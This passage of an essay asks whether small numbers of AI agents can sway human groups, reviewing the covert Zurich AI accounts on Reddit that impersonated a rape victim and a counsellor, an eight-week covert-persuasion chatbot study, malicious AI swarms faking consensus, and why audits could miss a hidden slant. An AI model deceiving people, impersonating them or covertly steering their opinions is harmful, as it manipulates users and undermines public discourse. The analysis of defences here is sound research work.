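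The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks, models and instructions all differed, and a group of three has fewer hidden facts to bring out than a group of five. Smaller groups might be easier to help, but neither experiment varied group size or the number of agents. Both asked participants what they thought of the facilitator, so participants knew it was there, but they weren't necessarily told it was a machine.

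## Which lessons carry over from animals to people

Language models changed what groups of people agreed on in laboratory games, but the players in those games couldn't leave. On a public platform, people can walk away, ignore an agent or find out what it is. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, place insect–robot groups and human–AI pairs in one family of hybrid systems, but that doesn't tell us whether a few agents have the same effect in both. Carrying the animal results over to AI agents takes an argument roughly like this:

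1. A small minority can tip an animal group.
2. People also copy one another, with positive feedback.
3. AI agents can pass as members of human groups, or people will accept them openly.
4. AI agents can be more persistent than people, and better coordinated.
5. Therefore, a few AI agents could redirect a human group.

The laboratory experiments already support the conclusion for small groups playing games. On real platforms, much depends on how many people the agents reach, which is not on the list.

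### Tipping and copying

The evidence that a minority can sway an animal group's choice is good but narrow, since it comes mostly from small groups choosing between two options in a space they couldn't leave. Online communities are often large, and their members can leave.

People copy one another, but the players who switched names in Centola's experiment lost money whenever they disagreed, and people on social media don't. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence spreads on Reddit, a large discussion site. They gave symbolic awards to posts and comments from either an account that looked human or one identified as a bot. A short message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that the post had won a lottery. The study covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a control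 group that got no award.

Over the next 12 hours, the awards did not make recipients post more and hardly changed how other users responded to their later posts. Recipients of a bot's lottery award posted less than the control group, and moral praise from the human-looking account brought recipients more votes. Both results came from many comparisons without correction, so either could be due to chance. An earlier Reddit experiment with anonymous awards and larger groups found that awards made people contribute more, and Reddit has since changed its award system. The null result may therefore have more to do with awards than with copying. One award is also a much weaker signal than several members visibly making the same choice.

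### Passing as a member

AI accounts have passed as people for months. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive that the moderators later released, 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, and found that the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history, in 43% of the comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

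According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. Jaidka and Ahmed put the publicly reported totals at 6 to 12 deltas per account. If that range held for all 33 accounts, between one in eight and one in four comments earned a delta for changing somebody's mind.

These figures probably overstate how persuasive the agents were. The team withdrew its draft paper, people come to this community wanting to hear the other side, and a language model had picked each comment from sixteen drafts. The accounts also worked alone, posting 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions, so two of them rarely appeared in the same one. The experiment is good evidence that AI agents can pass as members, but it didn't test whether several of them together could sway a discussion.

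The dispute that followed was about consent. The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that nobody had asked them, and that the team had manipulated members instead of observing them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The team also used a language model to guess users' age, ethnicity and politics, and its instructions to the model falsely stated that those users had given informed consent. The university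 formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

I think the moderators have the better case on whether secrecy was necessary, because later researchers tested covert persuasion on people who had agreed to take part in a study.

 

In Oda and colleagues' Reddit experiment, recipients wrote back significantly more often to the human-looking account than to the account that was openly a bot, so it matters whether an agent passes as human. But passing may not last, since Reddit hid the posts of two of the human-looking accounts about six months into the experiment.

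### Winning people over by argument

An agent that argues well may not need to pass as a person to persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

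| Human persuaders | Points moved by the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

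AI agents can change people's preferences through argument, which has no counterpart in the animal experiments because fish can't be persuaded this way. Among people who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. An agent could therefore recruit a minority of people without being a member of the group.

But these were paid, private conversations with nobody else there to respond, and the effect faded. Among people the team contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

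### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The rest kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

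When support for the policy was treated as a yes-or-no vote, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The true covert effect could easily be zero. On a finer scale of attitudes, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert chatbot was persistent but seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of its users, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Users heard about basic income in two or three conversations on average, at a typical length of 54 words, or roughly 100 to 160 words over eight weeks. A single open conversation contained 212.

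Even among people whom the argument reached, the estimated effect was under a fifth of the open conversation's, so low exposure explains only part of the gap. Fading probably explains some of the rest, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly favoured it. This moved attitudes about half as much as the open conversation on basic income did, and over half of the shift remained three weeks later. A covert slant seems to work better when people are already discussing the subject.

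When a chatbot pushes harder, people are more likely to notice and think less of it. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and people noticed at once. Even the restrained chatbot in the experiment seemed more biased to its users, who were less willing to recommend it but used it as much as before.

A chatbot that talks to each user separately resembles the heated floor under the bees more than a robot in a shoal. One change to its instructions affects every user, so the number of agents makes little difference. Velez and colleagues point out that even a tiny shift could matter in a close election.

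### Persistence and coordination

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) describes the nearest human equivalent of a team of lures. In a malicious AI swarm, agents with lasting identities and memories pursue a shared goal, vary their wording and adapt to how people respond. Because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, many apparently independent accounts could create a false consensus. The replica sticklebacks exploited the same weakness, since they looked like separate fish but were all moved by one motor.

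Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and report no measured case of a swarm changing a group's mind. In the best-studied older campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human operators to run Twitter accounts in 2016. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied how exposure to the campaign related to attitudes and voting. According to the Science article, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

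Schroeder's team argues that AI removes the cost and speed limits that held back human operators. That is plausible, but cheaper posts alone would not have reached the other 99% of users. Agents that join communities and stay for months might reach them, but nobody has published a field test of that.

### When the agents are not few

Animal researchers asked how few robots were enough because robots are expensive. AI agents are cheap to copy. For agents to make up a share $s$ of a group with $N$ people in it, an operator needs

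$$\frac{sN}{1-s}$$

of them. Reaching a quarter takes one agent for every three people, or 1,000 agents in a forum with 3,000 active members. A human movement would struggle to recruit 1,000 people who never give way, but an operator can create them with software. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) cites an estimate that bots already produce about 20% of social media conversation about global events, and describes a platform, Social.AI, where one person can interact with dozens of agents.

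In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) mapped who reposted whom on Twitter on 7–8 June 2020, at the height of the George Floyd protests. Bots may have outnumbered people among the 92,078 core accounts. The researchers' software classified 55% of these accounts as bots, or 42% with a stricter cut-off. By September, ties between people had thinned more where bots had been more closely connected to them, especially among supporters of the movement. The researchers suggest that bots add noise that makes talking to other people less rewarding.

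If that is right, bots can damage a group without steering it, much as the robot that always swam clockwise loosened the zebrafish shoal. But the study is observational, and bots may gather in communities that are about to thin out anyway. A tightly linked community also has more ties to lose, and probably more links to bots. The researchers controlled for each community's density before the protests, but their listed controls don't include its density at the peak.

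### What people can do that fish can't

People hold on to opinions and habits for years. In Centola's model, a longer memory made groups harder to tip, so lasting identities should have the same effect. The AI's persuasive effect faded over several months, which fits this.

People also belong to many groups. Somebody who meets a manufactured consensus in one forum may hear the opposite view at work, and in the voter model a single committed opponent is enough to keep a lone agent from gaining complete control. But belonging to many groups protects people only if those groups are independent. Schroeder's team expects AI swarms to plant the same story in many communities at once, so that it seems to have support everywhere.

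People can reason about what they hear, but this may protect them less than one would hope. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that a persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

Finally, people can learn that an agent is artificial and warn others who never met it, which sticklebacks can't do. But suspicion also does harm. After the Reddit experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Users may also mistake real people for bots, and some operators may welcome having their bots exposed because it spreads distrust.

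### Uses worth keeping

The abilities that make AI agents worrying can also help people. In the last of Hackenburg's experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. A small charity that can't afford canvassers could benefit. But about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

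Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Hearing many claims may also leave people better informed, but only if the claims are true, and accuracy varied widely between models. In laboratory games, bots whose behaviour was slightly random helped groups coordinate. Open AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency in a language to take part in civic life. On Reddit, openly labelled bots already explain rules and moderate discussions.

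Helpful agents have the same trouble reaching people, as the Reddit awards showed. But people can invite a helpful agent, and someone who wants help will sit through the long conversation that a covert persuader rarely gets.

Helpful agents are unlikely to cancel out harmful ones, though. Schroeder's team argues that platforms reward outrage and fear, and that well-meaning operators can't use deception or impersonation to compete.

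### Disclosure

Oda's team calls for clear labels on artificial agents, because people respond differently to accounts they believe are human. Labels should not make helpful agents much less effective. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The bots in the colouring game also helped just as much when players knew about them.

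The same finding is a reason not to rely on labels, since a label that doesn't make an agent less persuasive informs people but does little to protect them. Dishonest operators won't label their agents anyway. Platforms could require proof that a user is human, but millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents depend on anonymity. Schroeder's team suggests letting verified people post anonymously, which would reduce some of these problems but wouldn't stop anyone from hijacking a verified account.

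Labeling an agent as an AI also doesn't reveal its purpose. Everyone in the eight-week experiment knew they were using an AI but didn't know its instructions. Disclosure would have to cover what an agent is promoting and for whom.

Velez's team proposes independent audits that look for changes in how a chatbot answers the same questions. These could work, but an auditor who held ten ordinary conversations with the covert chatbot would have had about a 70% chance of missing its argument. Asking about jobs and money would find the argument faster. The chatbot also argued against whatever each user believed, so its answers might show no overall lean unless the auditor posed as users with different opinions.

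### Counting agents

Platforms could publish how many agents each group contains, because the share of agents seemed to matter when language models joined groups of people in the laboratory. Schroeder's team wants audited figures on bot traffic, and Li and colleagues want platforms to track how closely bots are connected to people.

The practical objection is that bot counts are unreliable. In the protest data, a modest change in the cut-off changed the estimated share of bots by 13 percentage points, and a platform that acted on such figures would silence some real people. Platforms also have a reason to undercount bots, because bots inflate the activity that platforms make money from.

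Even an accurate count of the AI agents in a group would be a poor guide to their influence. A few persistent robots had more influence than many cockroaches, and a thousand accounts run by one operator are closer to one voice than to a thousand. Counting operators would be more informative, but they are harder to identify. No single cap on agents would suit every group, because tipping points vary greatly with how members respond to one another.

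### Limits on coordinated agents

Schroeder's team recommends that platforms continuously look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, give artificial engagement less weight in rankings and deny it advertising revenue. These measures target behaviour, so nobody has to decide which opinions are true.

A detector could mistake real protests for swarms of AI agents, because both are sudden and coordinated. Operators can also train agents to imitate a grassroots campaign. Governments could enforce rules against manipulation selectively, and some politicians benefit from that manipulation.

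Limiting how fast and how much an agent writes would be simpler, and in Hackenburg's experiments it removed the AI's lead over the best human persuaders. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater, and the limit would make helpful agents less informative. An operator could also get round it by running ten slow agents instead of one fast one.
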